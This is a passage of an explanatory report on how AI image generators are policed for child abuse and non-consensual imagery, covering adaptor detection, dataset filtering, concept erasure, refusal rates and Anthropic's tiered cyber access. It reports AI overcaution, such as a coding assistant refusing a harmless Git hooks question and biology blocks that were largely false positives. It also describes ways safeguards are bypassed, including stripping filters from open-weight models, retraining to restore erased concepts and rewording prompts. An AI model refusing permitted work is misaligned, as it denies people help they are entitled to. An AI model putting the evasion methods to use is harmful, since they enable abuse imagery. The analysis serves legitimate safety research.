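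The program never decodes an image. The researchers also chose not to tune the noise for better accuracy, because tuned inputs might steer a model towards making CSAM and could count as intent to make it. A legal question may remain, because after the last step the computer holds numbers that a decoder could turn into a picture, and these might count as convertible data under the official guidance on illegal images. A prosecution on that basis seems unlikely, but an examiner outside an authorised organisation would be wise to take legal advice first.

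### How well the method worked

The researchers began with adult pornography, which they could legally use. They trained 1,000 adaptors on explicit images and 1,000 on ordinary ones, and varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the adaptors' raw weights.

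Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adaptors came from the same image collections as the training adaptors. The researchers then held back one whole collection of each type to see whether the classifiers had learned something general about explicit content. Both still did well, though Gaussian probing was better on SDXL and the raw weights were better on the other two models.

A further experiment suggested that the raw-weight classifier had succeeded partly for the wrong reason. The researchers tested whether each classifier could distinguish two collections of the same type, such as two sets of ordinary pictures. A classifier that responds only to explicitness should do no better than chance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing performed close to chance, while the raw-weight classifier could often identify the collection. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also seemed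 to pick up some features of the collections.

The team then tested both methods on adaptors from CivitAI, a website for sharing image models. These are harder to classify because their makers used different settings, images and versions of the base models. The labels are also less certain, since the researchers had to infer an adaptor's type from its description, sample pictures and user reports. On SDXL, Gaussian probing ranked a random explicit adaptor above a random ordinary one about 92% of the time, about as often as the raw-weight classifier did. Gaussian probing kept its accuracy when the researchers altered the adaptors as an uploader might to avoid detection, but the raw-weight classifier became much less accurate.

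For the final experiment, authorised organisations gave the team access to adaptors specialised for CSAM, without the team possessing them or handling any illegal images. The classifier sorted these and ordinary and adult adaptors from CivitAI into three groups. It identified every CSAM adaptor in the test: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. The raw-weight classifier did much worse, probably because it had too few examples for the amount of data in each one.

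The false positive rates are less clear because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the main text, the rates are highest for FLUX, where the classifier wrongly flagged 4.21 percent of ordinary adaptors and 1.90 percent of adult ones as CSAM. A figure caption gives a rate of 2 to 4 percent for adult adaptors, and under 1 percent for ordinary ones on the other two base models. The two FLUX figures may have been swapped in the main text, which would explain the difference from the caption.

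The difference matters because a flag on a landscape adaptor is almost certainly a mistake, while a flag on an adaptor for adult pornography might be a mistake, but the maker could also have included illegal images in the training set without anyone noticing. FLUX may have had more errors partly because security and computing limits restricted the team to four noise samples per adaptor instead of 512, which makes the average about eleven times as noisy.

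### What a flag would mean on a large platform

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose a platform receives 300,000 adaptors, 0.1 percent of them (300) are specialised for CSAM, and the classifier catches all 300. The total and the percentage are both assumptions, though CivitAI alone has reported hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a single month.

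| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 1% | 300 | 2,997 | 9% |
| 4.21% | 300 | about 12,600 | 2% |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, ten out of eleven flagged uploaders would have done nothing wrong. That would make automatic removal hard to justify, and automatic reports to the police even harder. The classifier would still help moderators decide what to check first, since it would reduce 300,000 files to about 3,300. But they cannot settle a doubtful case by running the adaptor and looking at the result, because the method was designed to avoid doing that. They would have to rely on the adaptor's description, its sample pictures and the uploader's history, or pass the case to an organisation with legal authority to investigate further.

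The same classifier would provide much stronger evidence in a police investigation. Suppose officers seize 100 adaptors from a suspect and have good reason to think about half are illegal. With a false positive rate of 4.21 percent, the classifier would flag the 50 illegal ones and about two legal ones, so 96 percent of its flags would be correct. A court would therefore need to know why the police examined a particular file as well as how accurate the classifier is.

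The classifier could still miss some CSAM adaptors, even though it caught every one in this small test. If it missed 15 percent of them, it would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the miss rate could be as high as about 8 percent for SDXL, where the test included 34 adaptors, and 4 percent for FLUX, where it included 74. A miss rate of 15 percent would leave about 45 of the 300 adaptors in the example undetected. These limits also assume that future adaptors will resemble the ones in the test, but offenders have a strong incentive to change their methods.

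Independent experts can check a detector properly only if they know how it works, but the same information can help offenders evade it. Computer-security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a weakness and wait for a repair before they publish. Mai and colleagues point out that this works badly for abuse imagery, because no central body coordinates such reports and the operator of an undressing service profits from the weakness. The team behind Gaussian probing has asked researchers to report flaws privately first. A defendant facing evidence from such a detector would still have good reason to ask how it reached its result.

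Gaussian probing is also limited to detecting whether somebody trained an adaptor directly on a category of harmful images. It cannot yet show what an unmodified base model can do, and it does not identify the person an adaptor depicts. If a woman suspects that someone has made an adaptor of her, a platform could check by generating pictures and comparing them with her photograph, but that could create new intimate images of her. Researchers have begun looking for ways to match a photograph directly against an adaptor's weights, but nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for moderation.

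### Intent, propensity and uplift

Specialisation can support a claim about intent, but no one has established how much specialisation is enough. There are few innocent explanations for an adaptor trained on thousands of child abuse images. An adaptor trained on adult pornography may well have a lawful purpose, but the tests described so far cannot show whether it does.

English law makes this easier in cases about adult images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied something for use as a generator of intimate images. Prosecutors therefore need not prove the maker's private aims, which settles a doubt that the word "purported" in the offence's name might raise. Defendants also have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. Direct tests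 like the face-swap audit could help here, because they show whether a promised safeguard works.

Investigators could also try to prove which images someone used to train a model. One technique, membership inference, estimates whether a particular picture was in the training data, often by checking whether the model handles it unusually well. Mai and colleagues find that existing methods do not consistently reach the very low false positive rates that a court would need. These methods work better on small adaptors, but the investigator must already have a suspect picture to test. For NCII, the investigator may also need to show that the maker combined a particular woman's face with sexual images, which nobody can yet do reliably.

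Propensity seems easier to measure, since testers can count how often a service produces forbidden images, but the result depends heavily on the requests they choose. Suppose service A makes nude pictures in response to 90 percent of explicit requests and never otherwise. Service B does so for 30 percent of explicit requests, but also for 5 percent of innocent ones. If 100 requests in every 1,000 are explicit, A makes 90 nude pictures and B makes 75. If only 20 are explicit, A makes 18 and B makes 55. To decide which service has the greater propensity, a regulator would first have to decide what mix of requests counts as normal use.

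Some AI researchers have extended item response theory, the technique behind Epoch's capability index, to measure models' propensities as well as their abilities. Mai and colleagues note that this work has concentrated on language models, so regulators have no established scale for image generators. The EU's "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" test will probably need such a scale, or at least an agreed set of requests.

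Uplift is even harder to show. Trials for biological weapons compare novices with and without a model, but a similar trial here would ask volunteers to make sexual images of people who had not consented. Researchers could use consenting adults as the subjects instead. They would then learn how much time and skill a tool saves, but not whether it leads more people to commit the offence.

Uplift also depends on the baseline it is measured against. With 109 unsafe face-swapping apps already available, one more gives its users almost no uplift. Removing any one of them would achieve very little, although removing all 109 could make a large difference. A law that measured each app's uplift separately might therefore clear every one of them. This makes uplift a seriously flawed test of individual liability, but it remains a sensible way to judge a policy's effect on the whole market.

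### Combined components and lawful substitutes

It is impractical for a large platform to check every combination of harmless files. A platform with 300,000 adaptors would have about 45 billion pairs to examine, before it considered different base models or groups of three. Police who have seized a computer have an easier task, because its files and settings may show which combinations the owner used. They would still struggle to say how much each part of a combination contributed to the result.

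Mai and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that a model's ability to combine concepts depends on the product of its separate abilities. As a simplified example, if a task requires three skills and each works independently 30 percent of the time, all three will work together in 2.7 percent of attempts. If each skill improves to 90 percent, the combination will succeed 73 percent of the time. An adaptor that improves one harmless skill could therefore greatly increase a harmful ability, provided the other skills are already strong. In experiments with real image generators, however, success at combining concepts also depended on the wording of the prompt.

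Many of these questions are hard to study because researchers cannot lawfully or ethically use the real material. Instead, they use adult pornography or ordinary pictures of children as a proxy for CSAM, and consenting adults as a proxy for victims of NCII. Success with a proxy may not carry over to the real material, because a model could represent that material differently and offenders may adapt their models in ways that researchers do not imitate.

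Gaussian probing is somewhat encouraging because it worked on adult pornography and also on CSAM adaptors. But the team had to retrain the classifier with real CSAM adaptors among its examples, so the experiment does not establish whether a detector trained only on lawful material would catch illegal adaptors. Organisations that already hold such adaptors lawfully could test this, and in Britain the section 111 defence could allow others to do the same.

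## Can a forbidden capability be removed without losing lawful ones?

Image generators can combine things that never appeared together in their training data, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned to depict both children and adult nudity may therefore be able to produce CSAM, even if its developer removed every illegal picture before training. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues call this "concept fusion" and list its prevention as an open research problem.

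Until someone finds a way to remove only the combination, a developer can give up the ability to depict either children or nudity, or keep both and try to catch requests that combine them. A model that cannot depict children cannot illustrate a picture book or a leaflet about vaccinations, and one that cannot depict nudity is of little use for life drawing, anatomy or lawful adult work. One research team took the more drastic option of leaving out people altogether and could no longer get the model to draw anyone, but few customers would want such a model.

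Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) combines nudity with a real person's likeness. Removing a model's ability to depict children does not prevent it, and a photo editor that cannot preserve a likeness is useless for photos of people. A developer who has to prevent both NCII and child sexual abuse material therefore has a strong reason to remove the ability to depict nudity, although nudity is harder to define than childhood.

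Developers can act at four points:

- **Training data:** they filter out certain pictures before the model learns from them.
- **Concept removal:** they alter a trained model so that it stops producing a particular thing.
- **Refusal training:** they teach a model to decline certain requests.
- **Prompt and output filters:** they add separate programs that check the request or the finished picture.

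### Filtering the training data

Developers have sometimes failed to remove even illegal images from training data. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open-weight model. Because models can combine concepts, child-safety organisations also recommend keeping all pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these organisations' recommendations.

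Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from training data would work. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 percent of the children but also flagged 35 percent of the pictures of people that contained no child.

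This filter removed 27 percent of a collection of 2.3 million pictures, although only about 7 percent of the collection showed children. By the team's estimates, roughly three quarters of the discarded pictures had no child in them, and the filter missed about 9,800 pictures of children. If it performed equally well on a billion similar pictures, it would miss more than four million.

The team then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of this collection and of a larger one of 34 million pictures of faces. They could not lawfully try to make CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a proxy, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

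To measure difficulty, the team calculated how many prompts a user would need for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered model trained on the smaller collection required 12 prompts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23 percent per attempt. The one trained on the larger collection required 9. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering adds up to about ten prompts.

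Filtering did raise the apparent age of the children depicted. Raters put the average at about 7.5 for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. This could make a model less attractive to some offenders, but a fifteen-year-old is still legally a child. It may also make output filtering harder, since a fifteen-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult.

This protection largely disappeared when the researchers trained the filtered models further. A user then needed at most one more prompt than with an unfiltered model, and the average age fell to between 10 and 11. For models adapted to show one particular child, filtering the original data made no significant difference.

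Better detection would not solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after further training, 87 out of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open-weight models.

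Glasses are an imperfect substitute for sexual content, and these models were much smaller than commercial ones. The researchers expect filtering to work less well at larger scale, because more pictures of children get past the filter and larger models generalise better. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a company would normally add other safeguards. Filtering might still be worth using as one of several safeguards.

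The burden on lawful users is easy to underestimate. Someone who asks a filtered model for a seven-year-old's birthday party may get a room full of teenagers. An ordinary user may give up after the first bad result, while an offender can keep trying until the model produces what he wants, so the filter can hinder ordinary users more than offenders.

Filtering also changed pictures of adults. The women generated for the prompt "mother" looked older, and the model trained on faces produced more paintings and fewer photographs of both mothers and women. It also became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show children. When the team tried filters with fewer false positives, some of these effects went away and new ones appeared. A standard measure of overall image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who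 relied on it might not notice these effects.

Filtering out nudity instead requires deciding what counts as nudity. *MONET* (2026), which describes an open training dataset, reports that pictures change gradually from clearly safe to explicit when sorted by a detector's score. The dataset excludes everything above a threshold, but any threshold would keep some pictures and discard similar ones. Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a model loses the capability. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures with high scores for explicitness, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce sexual content.

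### Removing a concept after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit an existing one. Most of these methods adjust some of the weights so that a word such as "gun" no longer produces a picture of a gun, while in principle leaving the rest of the model intact.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion, using 79 everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. Before editing, about 92 percent of the pictures showed the object in the prompt. After editing, the removed object still appeared in 23 to 35 percent of pictures, depending on the method and the program that checked the results. Objects that the model was supposed to keep appeared in only 53 to 68 percent of the pictures that should have shown them.

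The losses were greatest for things similar to the target. Removing red cars, for example, damaged the model's pictures of red buses. If the same pattern holds for human bodies, removing naked adults would do most damage to pictures of swimmers, dancers and anatomical figures. But the study deliberately left out people, so this is only an inference.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found a similar pattern in five removal methods tested on 206 concepts, including celebrities, art styles and sexual content. Most methods were noticeably worse at blocking a concept when the prompt described it without naming it. Most also damaged similar lawful concepts more than random ones, and some increased the model's bias towards showing men and white people. General image quality usually stayed about the same or improved so, as with data filtering, an average score hid these losses.

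One explanation is that these methods remove less than their name suggests. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) concludes that they mainly disrupt the connection between words and images without fully removing the concept. This explanation fits the finding, cited by Mai and colleagues, that nudity can reappear when a user edits an existing picture.

A removed concept can also come back by accident. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) removed guns from a model and then trained it to draw a particular dog. With one widely used removal method, the failure rate on ordinary test prompts rose from 2 to 24 percent. With the researchers' own method, it rose from zero to 6 percent. They acknowledge that no existing method of this kind can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept when someone trains it to do so. They recommend testing a model again after each adaptation and treating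 safety as a "lifecycle property".

For CSAM, Kale and colleagues want a stricter standard, under which the illegal pictures have no remaining effect on the model's output. Current removal methods offer only probabilistic guarantees of this. Retraining without the pictures would meet the standard, but the model could still combine the concepts of children and nudity if it had learned them separately.

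### Refusals and filters

The remaining safeguards leave the ability in place and are meant to control its use. In principle, this restricts lawful users less, because a filter can allow depictions of children and of nudity separately and block only the combination, but in practice filters also block many harmless requests.

The most useful measurements come from *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to write harmless prompts that looked dangerous and paired them with harmful versions. The table gives the refusal rates for sexual content. The study kept only harmless prompts that were likely to be refused, so the rates for these are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

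| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers (OpenAI) | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all the categories, which also included violence, privacy and copyright, safer generators tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness.

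The figures for sexual content suggest that the trade-off is less strict than that. The developers' version of DALL-E 3 refused almost as many harmful prompts as Imagen 3 but only half as many harmless ones. This category had only about 200 harmful prompts, so a score of 98.5 percent means about three failures. A generator that passed all 200 could still have a true failure rate of 1.5 percent, so the test does not show that Imagen 3 was any safer here.

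Some filters performed worse. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent of the harmless prompts but only 58 percent of the harmful ones. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. One or both models refused a request for a video game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a request for smugglers planning a real operation. A filter like this probably reacts more to alarming words than to what the picture would show.

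The researchers also tried having a language model reword the harmless prompts before the generator received them. For sexual content, this reduced Imagen 3's refusals from 68 to 50.5 percent, but only about two thirds of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

It is hard to say how much refusal training contributes to these results, because Cheng and colleagues tested each generator from the outside, where a refusal by the model looks much the same as one by a separate filter. Most of the evidence on image generators concerns whole services rather than models alone. Kale and colleagues add that the prompts developers use for refusal training may not resemble what offenders write, and that most organisations cannot lawfully hold the material needed to build an accurate detector.

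Users can bypass or alter the safeguards of a model with open weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large relied on a separate program that checked finished pictures, and the person running the model decides whether to use that program. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a user can alter those too. The low refusal rates in the table therefore come from a filter that was weak to begin with and that a user could also remove.

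### Nudes, anatomy and swimwear

Art is the lawful category with the clearest error rates. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers that detect explicit pictures. They wrongly flagged 7.4 to 35.8 percent of the nudes in a collection from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, and 21.5 to 47.9 percent of contemporary works that had already been censored.

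The second collection consists of hard cases by design, and the study counted every artistic nude as safe, which some platforms would dispute. The classifier with the fewest false alarms flagged nudity less often but was no better at telling art from pornography. Choosing it would block fewer paintings but let more pornography through.

These classifiers moderate finished pictures, but developers use similar programs to filter training data. An artist can usually complain when a platform removes a painting, but someone using a model trained without such paintings sees only that it draws nudes badly.

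Error rates for other lawful material are much harder to find. OVERT puts everything sexual into one category, so it can't be used to measure how often a generator refuses an anatomical drawing or a sex-education poster. The evidence on breastfeeding, swimwear and consensual adult work is largely anecdotal, but the wording of filter rules gives some idea of what they would block.

*SafeVision* (2025), a system for moderating images, has a category for "All the images that show naked woman breast". Taken literally, this includes pictures of breastfeeding and diagrams showing how to check for breast lumps. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) also treats exposed nipples and genitals as a warning sign, but it makes exceptions for medical and educational pictures, cultural customs and sports such as sumo.

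Newer models can apply detailed rules fairly well. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) tested whether a model that reads both text and images could separate pictures that broke a rule from acceptable ones that came close to breaking it. For exposed breasts, the model caught 98.3 percent of the violations and flagged no acceptable pictures. For genitals, it also flagged no acceptable pictures but missed about one violation in ten. It did better when the researchers replaced vague words such as "suggestive" with measurable criteria.

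This makes it harder to defend a crude rule as technically necessary. But a detector's accuracy depends on the rule it applies. If the rule forbids every bare breast, blocking a picture of breastfeeding counts as a correct result, so a developer could block every such picture and still report an error rate of zero.

Exceptions would help much less with consensual adult work, because a filter can't detect consent. Unless a service can check consent some other way, it has to block all nude pictures of real people or accept that some will be non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Blocking them all excludes adult performers who want to edit their own pictures. X's ban on editing images to put real people in revealing clothing raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since it presumably also stops a swimwear company from editing photographs of its own models.

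### Is a coarse filter a fair price?

Supporters of coarse filters can argue that an illustrator's wasted afternoon is a small loss compared with the severity and growth of the harm. Mai and colleagues cite an Internet Watch Foundation figure of a 26,385 percent increase in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large means the starting number was tiny, but the change in the material is alarming too. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, offenders quickly adopted the open-source video models released in 2025, and within a year their output went from simple clips to films with several characters and scenes.

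The comparison is fair only if the filter prevents some of the abuse. An output filter on a hosted service probably does, since the operator controls every request. The case for removing children from the training data of an open-weight model is much weaker, because the removal limits every lawful user but barely hinders an offender who trains the model further.

The second position is that the loss of lawful uses falls on particular groups and seldom shows up in overall figures. Suppose 1 percent of lawful requests to a service involve nudity or anatomy, and the filter wrongly refuses a third of those but no other lawful requests. The company can report that it refuses about 0.3 percent of lawful requests. A medical illustrator whose requests mostly fall in that 1 percent may have close to a third of them refused. The shift towards men and white people after concept removal, and the changes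 in pictures of mothers, are just as easy to miss in an average.

A strict filter is sometimes justified. *Evaluation without Generation* gives the example of a platform that tolerates some adult content but nothing involving minors. That seems sensible, because a false alarm about a child's picture deprives the user of one image, while a miss may add to the abuse of a real child. For adult nudity in a painting, the harm from a miss is usually slight, so the same strictness is hard to justify. It would be a mistake to apply one threshold for "unsafe" pictures to both.

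A company that accepts a coarse filter should still measure what it blocks. Koltermann reports Creţu's view that companies should test their safeguards against realistic adversaries, publish the results and assess collateral effects. Many companies have endorsed child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those work. Companies may be justified in keeping a filter's details secret, since offenders would study them, but offenders seem less likely to benefit from knowing what share of anatomical drawings a service refuses.

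### What "reasonable and adequate" safeguards could mean

The EU's duty to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is easiest to apply to hosted services, because a provider can combine several of these measures, test the whole service and repair it when users find a weakness. In 2025, four of the five systems in the OVERT table refused nearly all the plainly harmful sexual prompts. That result alone doesn't show that a service is adequate, because the test excluded prompts designed to defeat the filters, but a provider that failed even this test would have little excuse.

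Open-weight models are a much harder case because none of the safeguards described here is certain to survive retraining. The EU's exception for significant technical modification probably means that developers need not prevent every such change. But the dog experiment suggests that developers could reasonably be required, at a minimum, to show that a removed concept stays removed after the ordinary, innocent adaptations many users make.

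Regulators will also have to decide whether the loss of lawful uses counts. The EU wording on safeguards concerns preventing forbidden material, and a provider afraid of a large fine has a strong reason to block too much. The word "reasonable" leaves room to consider lawful uses as well. An authority could ask for the share of harmful requests that got through and the share of lawful ones that the service refused in the same test, with separate figures for art, medicine and education. If it asked only for the first, Imagen 3 would look slightly better than the developers' version of DALL-E 3, and its refusal of twice as many harmless prompts would go unreported.

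## Can lawful users get capabilities that others are refused?

Most image filters apply the same rules to everyone, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have begun to let approved users get help with tasks that the same models refuse to do for others. This approach tries to answer the most common objection to capability rules, that nearly every dangerous ability also has good uses.

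Just Security calls dual use "a poor defense" for a model when its developers can foresee the harmful use, the harm is severe, and proportionate controls can reduce it. The article compares such models to explosives, which have legitimate uses but are not allowed in consumer products. It suggests that the same reasoning could extend from Grok to models that write malware or explain how to make dangerous substances.

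Foreseeability rules out very little, since anyone who releases a model that writes software can foresee that somebody will ask it for malware. Severity varies more, from a defaced website to a failed power grid. The third condition, proportionality, usually decides the matter. A control is proportionate only if its benefit justifies the burden it imposes, and much of that burden falls on people with good reasons to use the model. Just Security, however, argues that regulators should judge models by their foreseeable harmful use rather than their "theoretical beneficial use".

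The comparison with explosives also supports licensing, a milder measure than a ban. The law lets quarries and demolition firms buy explosives under licence. Licensing works less well for information, however, because inspectors can't count copies of a model's answer as they can sticks of dynamite, and a licensed user can pass the answer to an unlicensed one at no cost.

### Software flaws and biology

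Security researchers often write an exploit (code that uses a flaw) to prove that the flaw matters. The software's maker can use the exploit to check that a repair works, but a criminal can use it to break into any computer whose owner has not yet installed the repair.

AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security practitioners, gives the example of someone asking a model to explain how an attacker steals login tokens, the data that keeps a user signed in. A filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish a person who wants to detect the theft from one who wants to commit it, because their requests look the same.

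The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on an open letter that said AI was already giving cyber defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. The signatories also expected AI models to carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, within months.

Filters can stop fairly ordinary work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Anthropic's coding assistant in April about new settings for Git hooks. Git tracks changes to code, and hooks are scripts that it runs automatically. The assistant replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and linked to a form for requesting an adjustment. That refusal wastes a few minutes, but one does much more harm when someone is trying to remove an intruder from a hospital's network, especially since the intruder may be using an open-weight model with no working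 safeguards.

In biology, too, knowing which changes help a virus infect human cells can help a vaccine team prepare for new strains, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Knowing a substance's lethal dose is useful both to a toxicologist setting safety limits and to a poisoner.

The case for refusing is stronger in biology than in software, for two reasons. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, whereas a software company can at least publish a fix. Also, most biologists are not racing against a weapons-maker, while defenders and attackers in computer security are often looking for the same flaws at the same time, so a refusal that slows the defenders helps the attackers. Refusals still slow biologists' research, and that loss is hard to measure because nobody can identify the treatments that arrived late. OpenAI acknowledges on a help page that its standard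 safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

### How often do the safeguards get in the way?

Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for both models, that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The company had set them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

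This trigger rate includes sessions that correctly triggered the safeguards, so it is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate. If 1,000 sessions in a million were malicious and the safeguards caught them all, a trigger rate of 5 percent would mean 49,000 false alarms among 999,000 harmless sessions, or 4.9 percent. The average also includes sessions that have nothing to do with security or biology. If a tenth of sessions concerned those subjects and every trigger fell among them, up to half of those sessions could be affected.

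When a question triggered a safeguard on Fable 5, it went to Claude Opus 4.8, at the time Anthropic's next most capable model, to answer instead, so the user was not necessarily refused. For someone with a simple question, this is much less of an inconvenience than a refusal. It is a bigger problem for someone who chose Fable because weaker models had failed. Opus 4.8 also had its own cyber safeguards, so a security question could presumably be blocked again.

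Biologists seem to have been the worst affected. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) described the problem the day after the launch. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

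An 85 percent cut means the new safeguards would block about 150 of every 1,000 requests the old ones blocked. If the other 850 were all harmless, at least 85 percent of the original blocks were mistakes. Anthropic may also have accepted some extra risk, in which case the share was lower. The remaining blocks will also include lawful work, such as a vaccine researcher's questions about virology.

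The figures for attacks that get through are just as narrow. After American export controls forced Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic brought it back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique that prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". If exactly 1 percent of attempts succeeded, and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic can make that harder by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. The 99 percent figure also covers only the technique Anthropic already knew about.

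### Anthropic's two versions of one model

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved users in security or biomedical research. A rule based only on capability would have to treat the two alike, although they differ greatly in what an ordinary customer can get from them.

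Access to Mythos has widened in 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) says that about 150 organisations received a preview in April. In June, Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Since October, people have been able to apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels of access. In the table, penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker in such a test.

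| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
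| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that a contractor, Persona, holds these images and that Anthropic staff can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

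Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation, membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a client reference or similar document from the past twelve months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

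Many of the other conditions are meant to stop outsiders from stealing an approved account. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days, and the two higher levels also require background checks and company-controlled devices. Organisations attest to these measures themselves, so the check relies partly on trust.

Some safeguards still apply to approved users. At all levels, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The model can know little about a user's purpose, since few criminals will state theirs. The programme leaves the biology safeguards in place, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals for work their level allows. By default, users must also let the company retain their data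 so that it can look for misuse, and a penetration tester's data may include a client's unrepaired security flaws.

OpenAI also limits who can use its models' strongest capabilities. In September, it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the most powerful capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In biology, OpenAI has an access programme for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it. Before approving an institution, OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls and what it intends to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though some blocks remain.

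### Who is left out

Independent researchers have more access under Anthropic's cyber programme than under OpenAI's biology programme, which is closed to them. They can get Defense Access, including Mythos, in about two days, but they cannot get permission to write exploits, however experienced they are. Many of them earn rewards from software companies for finding flaws, and a company may not pay until the researcher proves that the flaw matters. Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation" but not "exploit development". Since an exploit is often the best way to validate a flaw, this limit is likely to affect these researchers regularly.

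The requirements also favour established firms. A tester who has just started a business may have no CVE credit, no second employee and no client from the past year. Without Red Team Access, this person will find it harder to do the work that would earn those credentials. A firm that wants to sell a security product built on these models needs separate approval for each one, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly.

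A university can apply as an organisation, and a student with a paid plan can apply alone. However, the evidence requirements for Red Team Access are written for testing firms, company teams and government teams. A lecturer who teaches students to write exploits fits none of these, although security firms will later want to hire those students.

Eligibility can also depend on how someone buys access. In August, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked how to join the programme through Cursor. The reply, in the forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, was that the programme was available to Enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

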